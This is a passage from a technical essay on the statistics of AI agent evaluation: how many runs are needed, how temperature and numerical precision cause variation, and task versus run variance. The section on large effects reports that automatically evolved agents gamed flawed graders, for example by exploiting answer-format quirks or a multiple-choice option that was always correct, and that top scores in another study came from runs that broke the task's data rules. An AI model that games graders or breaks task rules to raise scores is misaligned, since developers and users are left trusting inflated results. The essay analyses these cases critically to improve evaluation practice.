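Their formula for the number of evolution runs per method is the power calculation above, with 2(σ² + τ²) in place of V. On Terminal-Bench the typical standard deviation is about 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point margin takes 7.85 × 2 × 4.1²/3.4², or about 23 evolution runs per method. Their figures for all four benchmarks are:

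| Benchmark | Evolution runs needed, one sweep each | Evolution runs needed, many sweeps each | How often one evolution run and one sweep per method identify the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A results table of the usual kind is barely informative on Terminal-Bench. It puts four methods in the correct order 8% of the time, while random guessing would do so 4% of the time and would name the best method 25% of the time. Telling two methods apart at a margin of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of published margins, would take 181 evolution runs per method on Terminal-Bench.

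The third column is the most useful for someone on a budget. Extra sweeps of the same artifact reduce σ² but not τ². On Terminal-Bench, most of the noise is σ², so testing each artifact many times cuts the required number of evolution runs from 23 to 3. On OfficeQA and ALFWorld, it only halves the required number, because the artifacts differ more.

The developer's planning tool is a fixed artifact, so testing it does not involve τ². Even so, with a σ of 4 points, detecting a 3.4-point gain on the 53 Terminal-Bench test tasks would take about 22 sweeps, or nearly 1,200 runs, per arm.

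Zeng and colleagues also tested the selectors by scoring 100 candidate skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks and comparing each selector's choices with the results of further runs. Given one run per candidate on a task, a selector picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the transcripts did no better, at 45% to 49%.

No selector could do much with one pass-or-fail result per candidate, so this failure is not necessarily the selectors' fault. If two candidates succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties, one run each picks the better candidate only 55% of the time. The transcript readers had more information, so their failure is more surprising. It is also evidence that close reading cannot replace repeated runs for deciding which version succeeds more often.

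Repeated selection on noisy scores then produced the exaggeration that Gelman and Carlin describe. Over 16 evolution runs of two methods, the scores inside the loop rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues tested the same artifacts again with eight times as many runs on the same tasks, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

The other half of the hypothesis, that proposers do write useful artifacts, has weaker support. In a second pool of 100 skills, giving each of ten tasks the best skill for it would yield an estimated success rate of 61.8%. But Zeng and colleagues calculate that picking the best of 100 noisy estimates would give 58.4% even if all the skills were equal. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences between skills, but this excess ranges from 2.2 to 6.4 points under other settings of their statistical model, and at the lowest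 it is no longer clearly distinguishable from luck. Both pools came from one model and mainly one benchmark, so selection may not be near chance elsewhere.

### Large effects and faulty graders

Defenders of small experiments reply that detecting a large effect doesn't take 385 runs. The formula supports this, as do AISI's counts, where 6 successes in 10 runs against 0 in 10 had a p-value of 0.011. A team that looks only for large improvements can test many ideas with a few runs each, ignore differences smaller than 50 points, and miss little that it cares about.

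Zeng and colleagues' results include gains of 10 to 40 points, large enough to stand out from the noise. They audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, with three models. For each benchmark, they looked for the one instruction in the evolved artifacts that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the instruction alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

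Most of these rules exploited a flaw in the evaluation. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the grader rejected correct answers unless they were written as bare integers. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5% before evolution and 51.0% after it. With a grader that recognised equivalent answers, the scores were 80.3% and 82.8%, so the gain fell from 39.5 points to 2.5. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about theorems, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option appeared in 85 of the 177 questions and was right every time, so a model could learn to choose it without reading the mathematics.

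After Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations that had such flaws, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A power calculation would not have caught the problem, because the gains were real differences in score. Rule-breaking can also inflate scores, even when the grader works properly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the task's data rules.

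The audit covered only one field, so it does not show that large effects are usually false. In that field, an automated search optimises the score directly and so tends to find whatever the grader rewards. A developer who adds a planning tool for independent reasons is less likely to find a shortcut by accident. Some gains also survived the repair. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, 5 to 8 points remained because the agent had learned to retrieve more of the relevant articles.

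The largest surviving gains were on ALFWorld, where two methods that rewrite harness code improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history. One evolution run changed only this setting and gained 29 points. An agent that remembers what it has already searched should find objects faster, so a gain this large is believable, and anyone can check the cause by changing the setting back.

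A large effect in a few runs is therefore a good reason to look for its cause before doing more runs. Suppose the agent had succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with the planning tool and 2 of 10 without it. The p-value would be 0.005, so luck would be a poor explanation. But if the grader gave credit for a file listing the dependencies between tables, the tool could have produced that result without helping the agent migrate any more tables correctly.

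## How much identical runs differ, and what temperature does

The sceptics' figure of 385 runs per arm assumes an agent that succeeds about half the time, which is where luck affects results most. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task would fail two or more of four runs only 1.4% of the time, so if it does, the developer should suspect that something has changed. The same result would occur 69% of the time if the agent's success rate were 50%. How much a developer can learn from four runs therefore depends on how much identical runs of that agent differ on that task. Many developers lower the temperature to reduce those differences, but this removes less noise than they expect and can make the agent better or worse.

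### How temperature changes a choice

A language model gives a score to every token it might write next. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens. It then draws one token at random with those probabilities. Suppose an agent is choosing the first word of its next step, and the model scores "search" at 2, "list" at 1 and "open" at 0.

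| Temperature | "search" | "list" | "open" | Chance that two runs choose the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 39% |

Dividing the scores by a low temperature widens the gaps between them, so the model picks the highest-scoring token more often. At temperature 0 this would mean dividing by zero, so the software just takes the highest-scoring token.

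Most tokens in a run are far more predictable than this one, but a run contains thousands of them. Even if two runs agree on each token 99% of the time, they will write the same first 100 tokens only 37% of the time. After the first difference, the model reads different text in each run, which changes the probabilities of every later token.

Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. With top_k, the software keeps only the k most likely tokens. With top_p, it keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, a top_p of 0.9 would rule out "open", because the other two words already account for 91%.

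### Why runs differ at temperature 0

Always taking the highest score should produce the same text every time, but the scores themselves can shift slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Models usually run in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, compared with about seven in FP32.

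A tiny error can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. At temperature 0, the model writes "know" on the first setup and "have" on the second.

Researchers ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together). In the 16-bit number format BF16, more than 90% of one model's answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems differed somewhere between setups, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest, had a standard deviation across setups of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.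 On the 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1 point, because gains and losses on individual problems mostly cancelled out.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that low precision adds noise at ordinary temperatures, but their evidence is weaker. At temperature 0.7, with 16 answers per AIME problem, that model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, it varied less in BF16 (0.4 points) than in FP32 (0.7). Random sampling alone could produce differences of this size, so the effect of precision is hard to see once the temperature is well above zero.

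*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the shifting scores to changes in batch size. A provider processes many customers' requests together, so the batch grows and shrinks with demand. The software divides the work differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the sums. An agent's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The article rejects the common explanation, which it quotes from Yuan and colleagues, that the order changes because a GPU's many cores finish unpredictably. He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

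To test this, He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. After He replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The GPU was still using many cores at once, so this result is strong evidence for He's explanation.

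Making runs repeat exactly slows them down. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and Thinking Machines' repeatable version took 42. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. A developer who rents a model usually can't choose either option. *Identical Runs, Different Results* fixed the agent versions and model names, but it notes that the software builds, server load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

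An agent also reads the output of its tools, and no change to the model can keep that output constant. A test suite may report that it finished in 4.31 seconds in one run and 4.35 in the next, and those digits enter the context. A download may be slow enough in one run to exceed a time limit. A mistake in the task can also make results vary, even if it is the same in every run. In one hacking task from an international testing exercise, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py". Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute 4 failures in 10 attempts to this error in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

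### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

To measure how much this matters for agents, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each combination on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs.

The gap between the best and worst of ten identical sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of a sweep's score, which depends less on the number of sweeps, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median standard deviation, two sweeps of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Anyone who runs one sweep before a change and one after will therefore often see a "gain" of that size even when the change did nothing.

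Temperature 0 didn't reduce the noise. The standard deviation rose in four of the six combinations of model and harness and stayed the same in the other two.

| Model and recommended temperature | Harness | Mean score at recommended temperature (SD) | Mean score at temperature 0 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
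| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The table shows that a developer can't count on temperature 0 to make an agent's scores steadier, but it doesn't establish that temperature 0 adds noise. A standard deviation from ten sweeps is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and none of the four increases is large enough to rule out luck.

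Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are within the first 1% of a typical run, so nearly all of the run comes after that point.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B attempted a task from the web framework Django twice at temperature 0. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked inside one file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. This shows how two runs can diverge, but one pair can't show that the wording caused the failure. Testing that would require restarting the agent many times from each phrase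 and comparing the success rates.

### What "nine runs" means

Bjarnason and colleagues use their standard deviations to calculate how many sweeps, which they call runs, a comparison needs for 80% power at the 5% level. The last column of the table gives their figures for a typical standard deviation as numbers of single attempts.

| True improvement | Sweeps per agent if SD is 0.7 | If SD is 1.5 | If SD is 1.8 | Attempts per agent if SD is 1.5 |
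|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 18,000 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

In the paper, nine runs consist of 4,500 attempts by each agent, or 9,000 for the comparison. A reader could easily miss this and conclude only that nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point improvement.

For an agent that succeeds half the time on one task, the success rate over four runs has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/4), or 25 percentage points, about 17 times that of a typical sweep's score. The difference between two such arms has a standard deviation of 35 points. The developer's 50-point gap, between 3 successes in 4 runs and 1 in 4, is therefore only 1.4 standard deviations from zero. With nine runs per arm, each arm's success rate would still have a standard deviation of 17 points. Getting a success rate as steady as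 one sweep's score would take about 1,100 runs of the task, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 9,800 runs per arm by the usual power calculation.

### Noise on a minority of tasks

A sweep's score varies little from run to run, partly because good and bad luck largely cancel over 500 tasks, and partly because many tasks involve no luck. If an agent had a 50% chance on every task, the standard deviation of its sweep score would be 2.2 points instead of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym imply that, in five attempts at each task, the agent succeeds every time on 15.5% of tasks, never on 47.1% and sometimes on 37.4%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, only about 27% of tasks have mixed results.

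The overall score can therefore stay stable while results on individual tasks change a good deal. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a set of 32 test scenarios five times with the model GLM-5.1. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks with the model Sonnet, and the agent passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. The amount of variation also depends on the model. On a common set of 50 tasks, results varied between runs on 18% of tasks with the steadiest model and on 46% with Sonnet.

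Some benchmarks vary even less between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving images and tools, repeated its full evaluation three times with each of two models and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. The models' ranks never changed. When a language model graded one fixed set of transcripts three times, the scores varied by nearly as much, so the grader may cause some of the variation between runs.

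Long tasks with graded scores can be much noisier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. For a typical pairing of agent and model, identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the averages of all six pairings. Comparisons of two pairings with three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Rerunning a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, so scoring error did not cause the variation.

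*Business Arena* (2026), in which models run a simulated business, reports a similar comparison as a reliability score, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between models. The score is 0.63 for one run and 0.89 for the average of five. Those figures are for a set of quite different models. Two versions of one agent usually differ far less, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation in their results. If the noise stayed the same and the variance between the versions were a tenth of that between the leaderboard's models, the average of four runs would have a reliability of only about 0.40.

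Before paying for runs with the planning tool, the developer should check how much results varied across old runs of the same task.

### More variation than the binomial predicts

The 25-point figure assumes that the runs are like independent tosses of one coin (a binomial model). Several 2026 studies found that this model fits agent results poorly when applied across many tasks. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek first predicted each success rate from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Repeated evaluations varied more than the binomial model predicts, particularly for agents. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary around the prediction, fitted much better on both a mathematics contest and an agent benchmark. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

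*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws, compared the same two kinds of model. The beta-binomial model better predicted results left out of the fitting, by 155 units of log probability (standard error 21). Seah and colleagues also got their best fit from a beta-binomial model, as HiBayES had on GAIA.

In a beta-binomial model, results from the same agent on the same task are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the success rate in n runs has variance

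p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a ρ of 0.2 and a 50% success rate, the standard deviation for four runs rises from 25 points to 32. Adding runs helps less than usual because the standard deviation never falls below 22 points.

What this means for a single task depends on what causes the correlation. One possibility is that agents are unusually good at some tasks and unusually bad at others, in ways that a single ability score can't predict. Repeated runs would then agree because the agent has a high or low success rate on that task. The binomial model would still work for that task, and the extra uncertainty would matter only for predicting results on other tasks.

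The other possibility is that runs made around the same time are affected by the same events, such as a provider outage or a model change. Eight runs on one task would then provide less evidence than eight independent runs. We can't tell the two explanations apart from one count of successes for each agent on each task. The first seems likely to account for most of the excess, since so many tasks are all-or-nothing, but the second is another reason to mix the arms in random order, and a reason to spread the runs over several days.

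### When temperature changes the agent

When the temperature fell from 1 to 0, DeepSWE-preview's successes dropped by a third with nano-agent and by nearly half with R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. An agent that always picks the most likely token may also repeat failed steps more often, though they did not test this. Devstral-2's score did not change significantly, but its recommended temperature was already 0.2, so the change in temperature was much smaller. This is therefore weak evidence that Devstral-2 is less sensitive to temperature in general.

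High temperatures can also lower success rates. In the cybersecurity strand of the international exercise, AISI, the EU AI Office and an Australian team tested two open-source models, labelled E and F, on hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task. They varied the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. Seah and colleagues report that Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures, while Model F's barely changed. None of the other settings they analysed with HiBayES, including the prompt and the removal of individual tools, had a clear effect.

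Seah and colleagues suggest that top_p and top_k protected Model F. Its top_p of 0.95 and top_k of 64 excluded the least likely tokens at every temperature, while Model E had no such limits. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too, and the teams did not test Model E with Model F's settings.

They also found that Model E explored more as the temperature rose. On Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, the number of different commands per attempt rose by 142% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the average score fell by 39%. Failed attempts last much longer than successful ones, with an average of 133 messages against 28 at the standard prompt, so more failures would by themselves raise the number of different commands. The increase therefore doesn't show that too much variety caused the failures.

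About half of the Intercode tasks had mixed results in ten attempts, 49% for Model E and 57% for Model F. Seah and colleagues nevertheless report that uncertainty stopped falling noticeably after five attempts. For a single task with independent runs, going from five to ten still cuts the standard error by 29%, so five isn't a natural limit. Uncertainty about a whole benchmark can level off sooner, because repeating attempts doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

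### Fixing the seed

Reusing a random seed makes the software draw the same random numbers again, but rounding differences can still change which token a given number selects. If the calculations and the tools are repeatable too, a developer can replay a run exactly. This helps with debugging because the developer can return to the moment before a failure and change one thing.

Replays add no evidence about the success rate. Suppose the developer makes the whole system repeatable and does four runs per arm with one seed. If the first run with the tool succeeds and the first without it fails, the other three in each arm will do the same. Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.029, but the developer has seen only one distinct run of each arm. Runs need different seeds to count as separate.

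A repeatable system doesn't remove luck from the comparison either. Adding the planning tool changes the prompt, and at temperature 0 an irrelevant detail, such as the tool's name, could make the agent perform better or worse. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing spacing or punctuation shifted models' scores substantially. The developer could measure this kind of luck by testing several harmless rewordings of the prompt in each arm, but that takes as many runs as using several seeds.

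It makes sense to test an agent at the temperature it will run at in actual use. If the planning tool mainly helps an agent that has gone off course, it may help a lot at temperature 1 and little at 0. A developer who lowers the temperature to get less noisy results could then discard a tool that would have helped users. Top_p and top_k should also match the values in actual use, because they determine how much randomness a given temperature produces.

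## Which tasks and agents a result applies to

Even if repeated runs always gave the same result, testing on only one task could still mislead the developer. The planning tool might make the agent succeed every time at a migration it would otherwise always fail, yet do nothing for the next task. The developer would not discover this by running the same migration more times.

The unit of replication is what an experimenter has to repeat to support a claim. It is the run for a claim about one task, the task for a claim about tasks in general, and the model for a claim about models.

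### Ten runs on one task or one run on each of ten

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of a company's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. One engineer picks a task at random and runs the agent on it ten times. Another picks ten tasks at random and runs the agent once on each. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in each engineer's estimate of the average.

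| Design | As an estimate for the tasks used | As an estimate for all the company's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on one task | 9 points | 41 points |
| One run on each of ten tasks | 9 points | 16 points |

The first engineer will probably see about nine successes or about one. Either result is a good estimate for that task but a poor one for the company's tasks overall. The second engineer gets a fair estimate of the average across the company's tasks but learns little about any single task.

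Suppose the first engineer sees 9 successes in 10 and the second sees 5 in 10, and a colleague combines them and reports 14 successes in 20 independent trials. The combined rate of 70% is not an estimate of either the first task's 90% or the company's 50%. More runs in the same proportions would make the 70% more precise, but it still wouldn't estimate either rate.

Pooling also exaggerates the evidence when every task has several runs. For this agent, ten runs on each of two tasks give as much information about the company's tasks as roughly three runs, each on a different task. Counting all twenty runs as independent is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication.

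### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the agent's success rate on task i, and let μ and B be the mean and variance of these rates over all tasks. B is the source of task-sampling noise. The outcome of a run on task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this variance over all tasks, W, is the source of run-to-run noise.

A single run on a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability μ, so its total variance is μ(1 − μ). The average of pᵢ² is μ² + B, which gives W = μ − μ² − B. Rearranging,

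μ(1 − μ) = B + W.

For the agent above, 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09. With R runs on each of n tasks, the average score has variance

B/n + W/(nR).

More runs per task reduce only the second term. If the n tasks are the only ones that matter, the first term disappears.

Pooling all nR runs gives (B + W)/(nR) instead. This is too small for a claim about new tasks, because B should be divided only by n, and too large for a claim about the tasks used, because B should not be included.

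Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Intervals that pooled a model's 495 runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and twice as wide for those 99. A model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems, so unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%.

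Those were single answers at a temperature of 0.3, and agents can be less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. Differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and the difficulty level. With five runs per question, pooling the runs as if they were independent would make intervals for new questions 1.5 to 2 times too narrow. The standard error recommended in the paper makes this same assumption.

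### Comparing two arms on the same tasks

An ablation measures a difference, and much of the variation between tasks cancels when both arms attempt the same ones. Let D be the variance of the tool's true effect from task to task, and V the sum of the two arms' run-to-run variances. By the formula that Araujo and colleagues use for patients, R runs per arm on each of n tasks give the average difference a variance of

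D/n + V/(nR).

If the tool adds the same number of points on every task, D is zero.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated these components from millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. When Wang compared models on the same questions, run-to-run noise was usually larger than task-sampling noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from task sampling was typically less than half that from run-to-run noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large for two training runs of a coding model that began from the same checkpoint. Wang attributes this to today's models being similar and tending to do badly on the same questions.

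Averaging repeated answers can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding questions, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages many answers per question.

These findings are compatible with the 14% limit reported by Zhou and colleagues, because that limit applies to a single model's score, where differences in difficulty do not cancel. Wang found that the main source of noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, it was run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.8 and task sampling at 0.2.

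There is less evidence on agents. The public SWE-bench results that Wang used have one attempt per task, so they can't be used to separate the two kinds of noise. The figure of a sixth comes from only one pair of training runs. Two versions of an agent that differ by one component should be at least as similar as two models, which suggests a small D. But a planning tool could help on long tasks and waste tokens on short ones, which would make D large.

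A developer can easily overestimate D from a few runs, because the observed differences vary across tasks with variance D + V/R. Wang subtracts V/R. In a test with five answers per question, leaving it in made the estimated task-sampling variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

### How to spend 24 runs

Suppose the developer can do 24 runs, 12 with the planning tool and 12 without, and wants to know how much the tool helps on tasks of this kind. Assume the run-to-run variance is 0.18 in each arm, which is close to the variance at a success rate of 25% or 75%. V is then 0.36.

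The table shows the standard error of the estimated gain under two assumptions about D. In the first, the tool's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, so D/V is 1/36, the ratio implied by Wang's coding comparison. In the second, the standard deviation is 30 points, so D/V is 1/4, the upper end of what Wang typically found on MATH500.

| Tasks | Runs per arm on each task | D/V = 1/36 | D/V = 1/4 | For the tasks used only |
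|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 18 points | 19 points | 17 points |
| 6 | 2 | 18 points | 21 points | 17 points |
| 4 | 3 | 18 points | 23 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 4 | 18 points | 24 points | 17 points |
| 2 | 6 | 19 points | 27 points | 17 points |
| 1 | 12 | 20 points | 35 points | 17 points |

Twelve tasks with one run per arm give the smallest error under both assumptions. The number of runs is fixed, so V/(nR) is always 0.36/12, and only D/n depends on the design. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same rule for a single agent's score. The design barely changes the error if the tool has much the same effect on every task, but using all 24 runs on one task nearly doubles the error if the effect varies a lot.

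One reason to repeat tasks anyway is that, as with patients, a single pair of runs per task can't separate noise from real differences in the effect between tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a plan for five runs on each of 880 coding tasks. If the five runs always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but checking whether they agree requires repeating some tasks. In the developer's case, using six tasks with two runs per arm would raise the error by 1% or 10%, depending on D, and would give a rough estimate of V.

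The other reason is the cost of new tasks, since someone has to write each one and check its grader. Let c be the cost of preparing a task and r the cost of one run in each arm. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to (D + V/R)(c + Rr), which is smallest when

R = √(V/D × c/r).

If adding a task takes as many resources as a pair of runs, the best number of runs per arm on each task is six when D/V is 1/36 and two when D/V is 1/4. Zhou and colleagues give the equivalent formula for a single model's score.

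To support a claim about tasks beyond those tested, the developer should reduce each task to one number, the difference between the two arms' success rates, and test those numbers. The sign test's minimum of six untied pairs then means six tasks on which the success rates differ, however many runs each task has.

### When more tasks help

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) show in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* what happens when an interval leaves out the variation between tasks. They built DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 phone apps with 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario can start in many configurations, which differ in details such as the amount, stored data, colours and opening screen. They tested three leading models with 20 runs per sampled configuration, then used the results to set up a simulation with a known true success rate.

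| What the bootstrap resampled | How often a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

More runs in the same configurations would have narrowed the first interval, but it would not have contained the true value more often. D'Oro and colleagues needed to vary the scenarios and account for that variation in the analysis.

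They also showed that a good score can apply only to the starting conditions tested. For each task that a leading model had solved, they recorded a successful sequence of clicks and keystrokes, then replayed it with a one-megabyte script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark where every task always starts the same way, the script solved 71.1% of tasks and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, where the starting conditions change, the script solved 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

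D'Oro and colleagues also report that changing one feature of a configuration, such as the colours, shifted success rates by an average of 9 to 21 points. Some of that is luck, because with 20 runs each, the measured success rates of two configurations with the same true rate of 50% would differ by about 13 points on average.

Adding tasks does little to reduce uncertainty that comes from the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, most of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its reliability score, like the one in *Business Arena*, is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences. On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking particular combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves, because a model that does well in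 one harness may do badly in another.

Their formula for ranking models on one benchmark is

reliability = M / (M + I/t + H/h + E/(th)),

where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. M is the variance of the models' lasting differences, I the variance from models suiting particular tasks, H the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and E everything else, including run-to-run noise. More tasks shrink I/t and E/(th) but leave H/h unchanged. If H equals M and there are two harnesses, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, with any number of tasks. Four harnesses would raise that limit to 0.80.

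On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability much more, from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

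The estimates for harnesses are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two harnesses' model rankings is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Some of the apparent harness effect may also come from the recording error that Liu found in the leaderboard's airline results.

### From one model to another

A developer who tests the planning tool with one model has a sample of one model, and the result may not hold for others. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which describes a method for building harnesses automatically, reports an example from a security benchmark. A harness built for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Gemma gained 32.2 points from a harness built for it.

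The effects of some components transfer better between models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) repeated its ablations of a coding harness with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Task-specific subagents added 5.9 points with Qwen and 4.5 with DeepSeek, while context compression lowered both models' scores. Planning also helped both, but the size of its effect depended more on the model.

To find out whether the tool's effect depends on the model, the developer needs a crossed design, in which each model attempts the same tasks with and without the tool. The interaction is the tool's gain with one model minus its gain with the other. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a larger crossed design, which runs several models and harnesses on the same tasks, and computes intervals by resampling whole tasks. It found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of the models.

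With 24 runs, the developer could try six tasks once in each of the four combinations of model and tool. If the run-to-run variance is still 0.18, the average gain over both models has a standard error of 17 points from run-to-run noise, the same as if all 24 runs had used one model. The difference between the two models' gains has a standard error of 35 points, so measuring it as precisely as the average would take four times as many runs.

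A non-significant interaction in such a small experiment is not evidence that the tool works equally well with both models. Two models are also too few to support a claim about models in general. In a test of that claim, each model contributes one number, its gain from the tool, so a sign test again needs at least six models to reach significance.

### Can one task be the whole target?

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, names the two quantities in this dispute. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

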